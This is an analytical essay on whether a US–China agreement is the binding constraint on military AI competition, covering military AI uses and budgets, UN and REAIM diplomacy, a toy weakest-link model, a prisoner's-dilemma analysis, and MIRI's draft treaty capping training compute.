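# Whether a US–China agreement is the binding constraint on military AI competition, and the alternatives to it

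## Military AI and the states that compete over it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, planning, cyber operations or the control of weapons. The two superpowers, the United States and China, lead in building it, and many analysts hold that competition in military AI will not slow until the two governments sign an agreement. Others think third-party states, meaning all other countries, can restrain the competition without waiting for such an agreement, by writing treaties that the superpowers join later or by controlling trade in chips. The disagreement is hard to judge in general terms because military AI includes both a warship's missile defences and a chatbot on a staff officer's laptop.

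A recent change in US terminology has made this harder. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name marks no technical milestone. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far exceed human abilities, so a US official who speaks of limits on SI may mean something as ordinary as targeting software.

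### What armed forces use AI for

The best-documented military use of AI is decision support, in which software sorts incoming information and proposes targets or plans, and a person gives the order. The Pentagon's flagship system is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines separate streams of data and intelligence for commanders. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. That figure measures speed rather than accuracy, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for the claim that Maven's targeting had become more precise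 or less harmful.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Warships have carried narrow versions since at least the 1980s, in the form of air defences with an automatic mode for missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to handle. The quantity is new. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October 2026 that the Pentagon would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in years to come. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, calls the stockpile "autonomous weapons". That label is loose, because a drone that flies itself to a point a soldier has chosen does not meet the definition. Hegseth gave no figure for drones that would choose their own targets.

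Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that Ukraine shows why militaries may not keep humans in control of targeting. Humans still piloted most drones at the front by radio, but both armies jam radio links, and a drone that can pick its own target does not need one.

Scharre expects AI to have its fastest and most dramatic effects in cyber operations, since malicious code needs no factories or supply lines. Automation is not new in this field. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, had to spread through networks with no internet connection, where its makers could not control it. Governments say little about current operations, so budgets are a rough guide. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget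 Request* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) includes over $20 billion for cyber capabilities, which covers both defending the Pentagon's own networks and attacking those of others. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a defender with the same tools can find that flaw and patch it first.

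The worry in nuclear command is that AI will come to advise on launches or order them. The standard cautionary example is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided on a hunch that the report was false. Scharre doubts that software could learn such judgement, because there is no training data for a surprise nuclear attack and no way to test whether a system that predicts one works. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with VRYAN, a system meant to estimate the likelihood of an American first strike from indicators such as stocks in blood banks. KGB officers filled it with worthless data because their superiors judged them on how much they reported. Several governments have recently given assurances that people will continue to make launch decisions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and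 Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are not sure that every nuclear power would keep to that, especially a weaker one that was losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision.

Finally, some governments treat frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, as a source of national power in their own right. The largest AI item in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request is $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. The programme would build government-owned data centres, because the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial ones. Such plans reflect a hope, or fear, that the country with the best models could gain a decisive strategic advantage,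 a lead big enough to dominate all others. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

### Three things an agreement could limit

Governments could agree on how they use AI weapons, which weapons they field, or how capable they let AI models become. These agreements would involve different parties, and a US–China agreement may be essential for one and irrelevant to another.

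Limits on use are rules of conduct, such as a promise that only humans will decide on nuclear launch. Scharre proposes another, an "autonomous incidents agreement" that would let each side know how the other's drones will behave at close quarters. It is modeled on the Cold War accord in which Washington and Moscow set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. Such rules don't require states to scrap anything, and a state can adopt many of them alone. But they are hard to verify, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a person or a program made a given decision.

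Limits on fielding apply to the weapon itself. Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because no major military power supports one, but he sees some chance for a ban on those that target people rather than tanks, radars or ships. He argues that armies need these weapons less and that the moral case against them is stronger, because a soldier can climb out of a tank and run, but "You can't stop being a person." Inspectors could count drones more easily than they could audit decisions, although two identical airframes may carry different software. Many countries can make drones, so a deal between the US and China alone would leave much of the supply unrestricted.

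In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible plants, but AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors would have to see deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Instead of controlling AI itself, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Far fewer states and companies have leading AI capability than have drones. The leading laboratories are American and Chinese, so controls on capability seem to depend much more on the consent of those two governments than controls on drones do.

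### An arms race, or a contest of adoption

Politicians and company executives commonly describe military AI competition as a race. Scharre has objected to the term for years. Scholars reserve "arms race" for cases where two countries drive each other to above-normal defence spending, as with battleships before the First World War, and he cites a Bloomberg estimate that AI took about 1% of the US defence budget. He said AI was "not even a priority", whereas the Joint Strike Fighter was one, judging by the money spent on it.

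Scharre instead sees a contest between militaries to adopt AI. If American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military uses technology that is five or perhaps ten years behind the frontier, the laboratories' lead "means nothing" on the battlefield. The advantage goes to whichever military works out how to reorganise itself around the technology, and he thinks it is unclear which one will.

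The spending half of this argument is out of date. Bloomberg's figure was a couple of years old when he quoted it. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy together, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), which is still only 1.3% of the total. For 2027 it requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, or about 4% of a $1.5 trillion budget. Including the $74 billion it wants for drones, counter-drone defences and other uncrewed systems brings the share to about 9%, if the categories do not overlap. Scharre's comparison with the Joint Strike Fighter now supports the opposite conclusion, because the Senate's spending bill has about $14 billion for the aircraft, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which is less than the Pentagon's request for AI and joint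 command systems.

The $46 billion for the AI arsenal is a multi-year request that Congress would still have to fund. It depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure that two senior Republican senators already doubted in June 2026 would produce a defence package. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of that package's $350 billion into ordinary funding, for a range of programmes. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department might respond to a possible shortfall by cutting expensive traditional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones. This suggests that autonomous weapons are a priority, but it is less certain that the spending amounts to an arms race in the scholarly sense, because American figures alone cannot show whether either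 country's spending is driving the other's.

The part of the claim about adoption holds up better. Maven's user base doubled in under nine months once a war gave people a reason to sign up. That is faster than a five-year lag would suggest, but growth in users doesn't show that the military has reorganised to use the system.

People who see a race for superintelligence are mostly concerned with AI research, not military procurement. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation could speed up the next, and a lead of months could turn into one that no rival can close. On that view, Scharre's five-year lag matters much less, because the decisive step would come before ordinary military adoption caught up. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility seriously and conclude that racing would be a grave mistake. The United States might lose the race, or set off a war through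 the security dilemma, in which each side's search for safety alarms the other. Humanity might also lose control of the technology. They also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so the race may so far exist more in American rhetoric than in Chinese policy.

The central question is how much a lead would be worth. James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps and Brundage volume, argues that even a state with an enormous AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in an operation it could never rehearse, despite decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from any network. This seems a strong argument against a disarming first strike, but it is less reassuring because, as Karl Mueller adds in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and a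 government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack.

Both descriptions can be true. Dozens of armed forces are adopting existing AI tools, while a handful of companies in the United States and China are trying to develop more advanced systems. Rules on use and fielding mainly affect the armed forces, and other states have considerable control over how their own forces act. If the companies' work matters most, the case that only the United States and China matter is much stronger.

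### Competitors beyond the superpowers

Russia is the third great power in the field. It has used cyberattacks to take down parts of Ukraine's electricity grid, and its war with Ukraine is the one in which drones have mattered most. Ukraine, a much poorer state, used explosive-laden drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage warships worth hundreds of millions, largely neutralising Russia's Black Sea fleet. Scharre expects others to copy the tactic. Israel has advanced military technology and has resisted new rules on autonomous weapons, and Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones. India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom also have the means to field such systems, and each has taken part in the diplomacy over them.

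Diplomacy on military AI takes place in three main forums. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, has hosted talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The current mandate for those talks expires in 2026. Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly and no single state can block a resolution, but the resolutions are not binding. REAIM, the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands began in 2023, covers military AI as a whole and operates outside the UN.

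*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records votes from December 2025 that did not split neatly between the superpowers and other states. On autonomous weapons, 164 states backed a General Assembly resolution that looked toward future negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the six against, and China and Türkiye abstained. A second resolution, on military AI in general, only arranged further informal talks. Türkiye co-sponsored it, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. In the CCW talks, India, Japan and Singapore have pressed for a narrow definition, under which a weapon counts as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself. Most other states want a broader definition, which would allow a future treaty to cover more existing weapons.

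## What it means to call an agreement the binding constraint

The General Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons may suggest that the powerful holdouts are the whole problem. Calling a US–China agreement the "binding constraint" on military AI competition expresses that idea more exactly. A binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened, would improve the achievable result, while loosening the others would not. The term comes from mathematical optimisation, and people often read more into it than it means.

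### Shadow prices and growth diagnostics

Suppose a bakery has enough flour for 100 loaves a day but oven time for only 60. It could sell one more loaf if it had the oven time to bake it, but more flour wouldn't help. Economists call the gain from loosening a limit by one small unit its shadow price. If each loaf earns $2, the shadow price of a loaf's worth of oven time is $2 and that of flour is zero. If V is the best achievable result and bᵢ is the size of limit i, the shadow price is λᵢ = ∂V/∂bᵢ, and the limit binds when λᵢ is greater than zero. The shadow price holds only near the starting point. Once the bakery has oven time for 100 loaves, flour becomes the limit and more oven time adds nothing.

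*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applied this idea to poor countries whose advisers had given them long lists of reforms. Governments have too little political capital to carry out the whole list, so the paper recommends starting with the reforms that have the highest shadow price, for "the biggest bang for the reform buck". These need not be the reforms that correct the worst policies. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do little for growth if firms have nothing they want to invest in.

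A country can therefore have a real shortage that isn't what holds it back. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Ghana with Thailand. By 2000, Ghana had the level of schooling that Thailand reached only in 2005, yet incomes boomed in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that uses the method to choose projects, gives a similar warning about credit in its *Constraints Analysis*. If a country has little lending, the banks may be short of money or businesses may have no reason to borrow, and cheap loans help only in the first case.

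The same ambiguity applies to the missing US–China agreement. The two governments may want restraint but be unable to settle the terms, or they may not want it much. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes these as feasibility and desirability, where desirability depends on how a government weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness. If the governments don't much want restraint, the missing treaty is a symptom of that, and a better draft would do little good, just as cheap loans do little for firms with nothing to build.

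### A toy model

A small model makes the claim easier to examine. Suppose restraint in military AI runs from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as any set of rules could achieve), and that three things cap it: the superpowers' consent, S; verification, V, meaning the ability to check that others keep their word; and the consent of other militaries, M. Restraint, R, can be no higher than the lowest of them:

R = min(S, V, M)

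*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) calls this a weakest-link rule, and it suits cases where every party has a veto. For illustration, let S be 0.2, V be 0.3 and M be 0.6, since nobody has measured any of the three.

Restraint starts at 0.2, with superpower consent (S) as the binding constraint. If Washington and Beijing then consent fully, S rises from 0.2 to 1, but restraint rises only to 0.3 because verification becomes the binding constraint. This is a general pattern. *Beyond the Financial Crisis*, a survey of growth diagnostics in Africa, describes development as a sequence in which each bottleneck gives way to another.

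Suppose outside pressure, P, such as controls on chips or trade, can partly restrain the superpowers without their consent. If only the stronger of consent, S, and pressure counts, the rule becomes R = min(max(S, P), V, M). With P at 0.25, restraint is 0.25. Raising superpower consent from 0.2 to 0.24 then has no effect, because it is still below P.

| Case | Superpower consent | Outside pressure | Verification | Other militaries | Restraint | What binds |
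|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | none | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Superpower consent |
| Superpowers consent fully | 1 | none | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Verification |
| Pressure replaces consent | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Outside pressure |
| Consent then rises a little | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Outside pressure |
| Consent then becomes full | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Verification |

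Full consent still helps in the last row, but it adds 0.05 where it would have added 0.1 without the pressure.

In the model, a binding constraint also differs from a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, though people confuse them. A necessary condition is one the result cannot do without. The consent of other militaries is necessary for any restraint above 0.6, but it doesn't bind at the starting point, where winning more of it would achieve nothing. A sufficient condition guarantees the result by itself. Superpower consent binds at the starting point but isn't sufficient here. To say that nothing can happen until the United States and China agree is to claim that their agreement is necessary, which is a stronger claim than that it would help most.

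The easiest thing to change may not be the binding constraint either. Hausmann and colleagues criticise governments that pass whatever reforms are "politically doable" on the assumption that any reform is good. Diplomats face the same temptation. Recruiting a few more willing states to a declaration is easy and produces a number to report, but in the starting case it raises M, which isn't the binding constraint.

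How far this applies in the real world depends mostly on whether the minimum rule holds, and it doesn't hold for every kind of limit. The rule fairly describes a cap on frontier models if one state that keeps racing can push the other to race too. It fits rules on use badly. If Japan requires its own officers to approve every target, some risk disappears whatever China does, so states' contributions add up instead of being limited by the smallest one. Hirshleifer treats the simple sum as the standard case for public goods. Under a sum, every state's contribution has a positive shadow price, so there is no single binding constraint.

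The model also wrongly treats consent and verification as independent. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that algorithms are harder to count than missiles. A government that expects to be unable to catch cheating has less reason to consent, so better checks might raise both V and S. But they might also lower S because, as *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* notes, the openness that proves compliance can expose weaknesses to an enemy.

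Hausmann and colleagues also worried about side effects of this kind. In their example, a country cuts the tariff on an input while still protecting the finished product. The cut makes an already over-protected industry more profitable, and the country can end up worse off. In arms control, a ban on one class of autonomous drone could shift spending to cyber weapons that are harder to monitor. Hausmann and colleagues concede that reformers can seldom work out such effects in advance, so they would concentrate on constraints whose direct effect is large enough to outweigh the side effects.

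### Signing is not complying

In the model, S stands for what the superpowers are actually willing to do. A signature is weaker evidence of that willingness than it looks, because an agreement passes through several stages before it changes anything. Signing a treaty shows that a government intends to join it. Ratification makes the treaty legally binding on the state, and in the United States it requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Implementation turns the text into orders, procurement rules and software settings. Compliance means that the armed forces keep doing what the treaty requires, including in wartime.

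States can stop at any of these stages or skip one. The United States never ratified SALT II, the treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme.

American sceptics expect China to follow the second example. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would hold the United States and its allies to their promises. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is milder, welcoming talks but warning that formal agreements between great powers can harm whichever side honours them. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can confirm what it intends.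 But the suspicion matters even if it is wrong, since American officials who hold it will not accept limits they cannot check. The sceptics' argument is therefore best read as a claim that verification is the binding constraint, because an agreement without it would add little restraint.

Talks are even further from compliance, though people who want an agreement sometimes count them as the start of one. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the US–China dialogue on AI to aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this mistakes a dialogue about reducing risk for an arms-control negotiation. It describes even the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion, a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, as too ambitious for the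 next phase.

The constraint is also different from the remedy. *Diagnostics before Prescription* (Rodrik 2010) gives the example of an economy that is too closed to trade, a problem Chile addressed by lowering import barriers, South Korea by subsidising exports and China by setting up free-trade zones. Likewise, if the superpowers' unwillingness is what holds back restraint in military AI, a bilateral treaty is only one way to change it. Each government could announce the same limit separately, or both could join a text that others wrote. Strictly, then, the binding constraint would be the two governments' unwillingness to restrain themselves, and overcoming it may or may not require an agreement between them.

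### Three tests

The claim that a US–China agreement is the binding constraint raises three empirical questions: whether competition would fall if the two countries signed one, whether it can fall if they do not, and where additional diplomatic effort would do the most good. The answers may differ for limits on use, fielding and capability.

Signing an agreement passes the first of these tests only if behaviour changes afterwards. Evidence of change would include one side deciding not to field a weapon, or its budget no longer rising in response to the other's. A joint statement of what both armed forces already do would not count. The size of the effect also matters. In the toy model, full consent raises restraint by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, which is worth having but leaves most of the competition in place.

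If competition can fall without a US–China agreement, then the agreement isn't necessary, and one good counterexample would show this, at least for that kind of limit. One possible counterexample is the declaration on military AI from the 2026 REAIM summit. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed it, but the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The declaration shows that states can write a text without the superpowers. It would show that competition can fall only if it changed how the signatories' armed forces act or influenced the superpowers to change course. If the 35 signatories restrained their own forces, military AI as a whole would become somewhat less competitive, even if the rivalry between Washington and Beijing continued as before.

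The third test is closest to what "binding" means, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe the shadow price of consent. Economists therefore look for indirect signs. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis 2022) lists four: the constraint has a high shadow price; changes in it affect the result; people work to get around it; and those who least need what is scarce do best. MCC illustrates the last sign with a desert that has many camels and no hippos, where water is probably the constraint.

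Two of these signs apply to diplomacy. First, states have taken military AI beyond the consensus-bound CCW to the General Assembly and REAIM, which looks like an effort to get around a constraint. This suggests that the great powers' refusal hinders these states, though it doesn't show that the other forums work. Second, if superpower consent is the binding constraint, restraint should have gone furthest where it needs that consent least. Failure everywhere, including among states with no stake in the US–China rivalry, would suggest some other cause.

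The best use of effort also depends on how easily each score can be raised. Suppose restraint in the toy model is the product of the three scores rather than the lowest of them, so that it starts at 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036. An extra 0.01 of superpower consent then adds 0.0018, while an extra 0.01 of other militaries' consent adds only 0.0006. But if a year of diplomacy could raise either superpower consent by 0.01 or other militaries' consent by 0.05, working on the other militaries would add 0.003 and be the better use of the year. Under the minimum rule, it would add nothing. Much of the disagreement over third-party states is about which rule is closer to the truth.

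Effort can also be split between constraints. Lippolis reports that the economist Rodriguez asked the growth diagnosticians why they would remove one constraint completely when it might be better to halve two. Under the minimum rule, raising superpower consent alone cannot lift restraint above 0.3, but raising both consent and verification to 0.6 triples restraint. If both started at 0.3, improving either alone would do nothing, and an analyst who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. MCC usually finds two or three binding constraints in a country, even with far better data than anyone has on military AI.

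The answer also depends on who is acting. An American president can directly influence whether the United States consents. A Dutch diplomat probably can't, but can work on inspection methods or persuade other armed forces to adopt a rule. Even if a US–China agreement would do more than anything else to slow the competition, working towards one may be a poor use of that diplomat's time.

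## The argument that the United States and China must agree first

A US–China agreement may still deserve that diplomat's time if nothing else can work without one. The argument that the two governments must agree first has four premises:

1. The United States and China hold most of the capability.
2. Each of them arms because the other does.
3. Other states will not bind themselves while those two are free.
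4. No outsider can compel either of them.

If all four premises are true, rules that other countries write before the United States and China agree will restrain very little. But some premises are much stronger than others, and some hold for frontier models but not for drones.

### Who holds the capability

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and customs and production records show roughly where they go. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Using Epoch's database of notable models, Dror Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

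Chinese companies own a smaller share than China hosts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates their share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. This figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch's median estimate.

The United States has an even larger lead in investment. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, according to the economics chapter of *The 2026 AI Index Report*, from Stanford University's AI institute. The comparison probably understates China's effort, because government guidance funds, which steer state money into chosen industries, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The gap in venture capital is similar. China's firms received 5% of the world total, slightly less than the European Union's, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments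 in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

Military spending is a rough guide to who can field weapons in quantity, because it covers whole budgets, including salaries. According to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles the standard figures, the United States accounted for 33% of world military spending in 2025 and China for an estimated 12%.

| Share of world total | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
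|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Venture capital received by AI firms, 2025 | 75% | 5% | 20% | OECD |
| Military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% | 55% | SIPRI |

China appears to be a distant second to the United States in chips and money, but its models trail by much less than its hardware would suggest. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, as Quartz reported from the Stanford index, and in 2025 China released 30 notable models to America's 50. An agreement on frontier models without China would therefore exclude the one country able to catch up quickly.

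The premise is weaker for weapons. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, points out that the ingredients of AI weapons, such as drone designs, explosives, graphics chips and open-source models, are already widely available and easy to hide. Ukraine, which accounts for 2.9% of the world's military spending, expects to build ten million drones this year. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned for 300,000 by 2027, though Hegseth's talk of millions suggests it has since raised that target.

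Ferguson nevertheless thinks that AI strongly favours major powers. He compares today's drone makers to the early internet industry, in which a few giants replaced many small firms. He expects enormous drone forces, run by AI models in big data centres, to replace smaller ones in the same way. So far, though, the most impressive drone force belongs to Ukraine, which is holding off Russia while spending less than half as much on its military. Ferguson attributes this to Russian incompetence as well as Ukrainian ingenuity.

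### Why each side arms

The second premise rests on the security dilemma, which can arise even when neither government intends to attack. When one government buys weapons for defense, its rival cannot be sure of their purpose and buys weapons too, which seems to confirm that the first government was right to arm.

AI makes the trap worse because much of it looks the same whether it is meant for defense or attack. Suppose the United States builds swarms of autonomous drones to sink a Chinese fleet on its way to invade Taiwan. The same drones could blockade Chinese ports, and Chinese planners could not tell from the airframes which use was intended. Software that finds mobile missile launchers is even more alarming, because an army would want it for both defense and a first strike.

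Game theorists represent such a choice with a payoff matrix. In the one below, each government either restrains its military AI or races, and each cell gives the American payoff followed by the Chinese one. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 points by doing the same and 5 by racing, because racing gives it a lead. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining itself, because it falls behind, and 1 by racing. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 point each, even though they would get 3 each if both restrained themselves.

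A promise doesn't change these payoffs, so even if China promises restraint and the United States believes it, the United States still does better by racing. Restraint can still hold because the two governments face the choice again every year, and each can punish the other's cheating by racing from then on. A government that cheats gains 2 points a year until the other finds out (5 instead of 3), then loses 2 points every year after that (1 instead of 3).

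Whether that is worth it depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed and how much a government cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it gives next year's payoff compared with this year's, and k the number of years before the other side finds out. Restraint pays if

δᵏ ≥ ½

A patient government, which values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's (δ = 0.9), will keep its word as long as the other side would detect cheating within six years. If δ is 0.7, the limit is one year. This is the best argument for a formal agreement with inspections over a pair of informal pledges, because inspections shorten the time it takes to detect cheating (k). The argument fails if one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage by racing undetected for a few years, because the other could no longer retaliate.

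It is unclear how far the United States and China arm in response to each other. Their military budgets do not obviously move together. According to SIPRI, American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, while China's rose by 7.4%. China's spending has now risen for 31 years in a row, through good and bad periods in its relations with Washington, which suggests a long modernisation programme more than a series of reactions. However, the American fall came mainly from the end of new funding for military aid to Ukraine, and deterring China in the Indo-Pacific remains a stated aim of US strategy. Total budgets are also a poor measure of competition in AI.

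Other rivalries are a more serious problem for the argument. Japan is arming because of North Korea as well as China. India's spending jumped after it fought Pakistan in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. Chinese restraint would give Japan and Taiwan one less reason to build autonomous weapons, but it would not change the incentives of Ukraine, whose war with Russia gives it the most pressing reason of all. Because the matrix includes only the United States and China, it can explain why those two race but cannot show that other countries' racing depends on theirs.

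### Why other states hold back

The third premise concerns that link, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, came close to endorsing it at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026. He told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma": they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026) includes the remark. The summit's result seemed to support his view, since fewer states endorsed its declaration than had endorsed the texts of the two earlier summits.

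Brekelmans's remark does not fully support the premise, however. He described Russia and China as "moving very fast". Russia would not be a party to a US–China agreement, so the Dutch army would still have to worry about Russian drones after it was signed. He did not mention the United States. Because the two countries are allies, a Dutch minister has no reason to fear that American forces will exploit Dutch restraint, and may even find restraint easier because American forces are there. For NATO members, then, the dilemma comes from Russia first and China second, while it is hard to see that Brazil faces it from any of these countries.

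Delegates at the summit also had reasons for not signing that had little to do with military disadvantage. Several told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of those relations, had made some countries wary of joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. A US–China agreement might improve the diplomatic mood, but it would not address that discomfort with concrete policies.

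The dilemma also does not stop governments from wanting rules. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), his speech at the same summit, Brekelmans called it unacceptable to entrust life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control, and he urged states to turn their principles into concrete actions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* advises middle powers to continue with REAIM regardless of how much the United States and China take part.

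Someone who holds the premise can answer that the Council is recommending measures that require little military sacrifice. Training for armed forces that are new to AI and shared rules of conduct put a state at little disadvantage on the battlefield, and some of them make its own weapons more reliable. But a ban on drones that choose their own targets could cause a state to lose a war. The premise seems right about limits that carry such a risk, for states that have a dangerous neighbour, and wrong about most other cases.

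### Whether outsiders can compel the superpowers

Taken literally, the fourth premise is hard to dispute, because no coalition of other states will inspect an American data centre by force. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. Russia, the next-largest military spender, spent an estimated $190 billion in 2025, a little over half of China's total and a fifth of America's.

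Outsiders have one source of leverage. According to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of America's 72% therefore depends on factories on an island that China claims. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain, and that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

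The usual reply is that the holders of this leverage cannot use it freely. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and would be reckless to cut off its protector. Washington has used chips to put pressure on China, which restrains one side and helps the other. Penalties could change the payoffs only if they took enough from whichever side raced, and nobody has tried to impose them evenly.

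Economic pressure also has limits. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, adopts the political scientist William Norris's condition that a demand must be proportionate to the issue, so no sanction will make a state give up an interest it regards as existential. If the superpowers see military AI that way, trade measures may slow them down but will not stop them.

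Outsiders cannot force the United States or China to stop, but they may still be able to slow them down or make them pay more. The argument that the two must agree first requires the stronger claim that outsiders can achieve nothing, and the dependence on TSMC is a good reason to doubt it.

### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

The fullest version of the argument is a complete draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Any country could join the agreement, but the United States and China would run it.

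An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of a technical body. Every decision to act would need both members' agreement, and either could veto what the technical body decided. The council could admit more members later. Until it did, a country such as France or India could speak at its meetings if invited, but would have no vote.

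The main limits apply to training, the process that gives a model its abilities. The draft measures a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic calculations, that it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to hand over the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

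The draft's limits are severe enough to forbid anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low on purpose, because nobody can predict a model's capabilities from the size of its training run.

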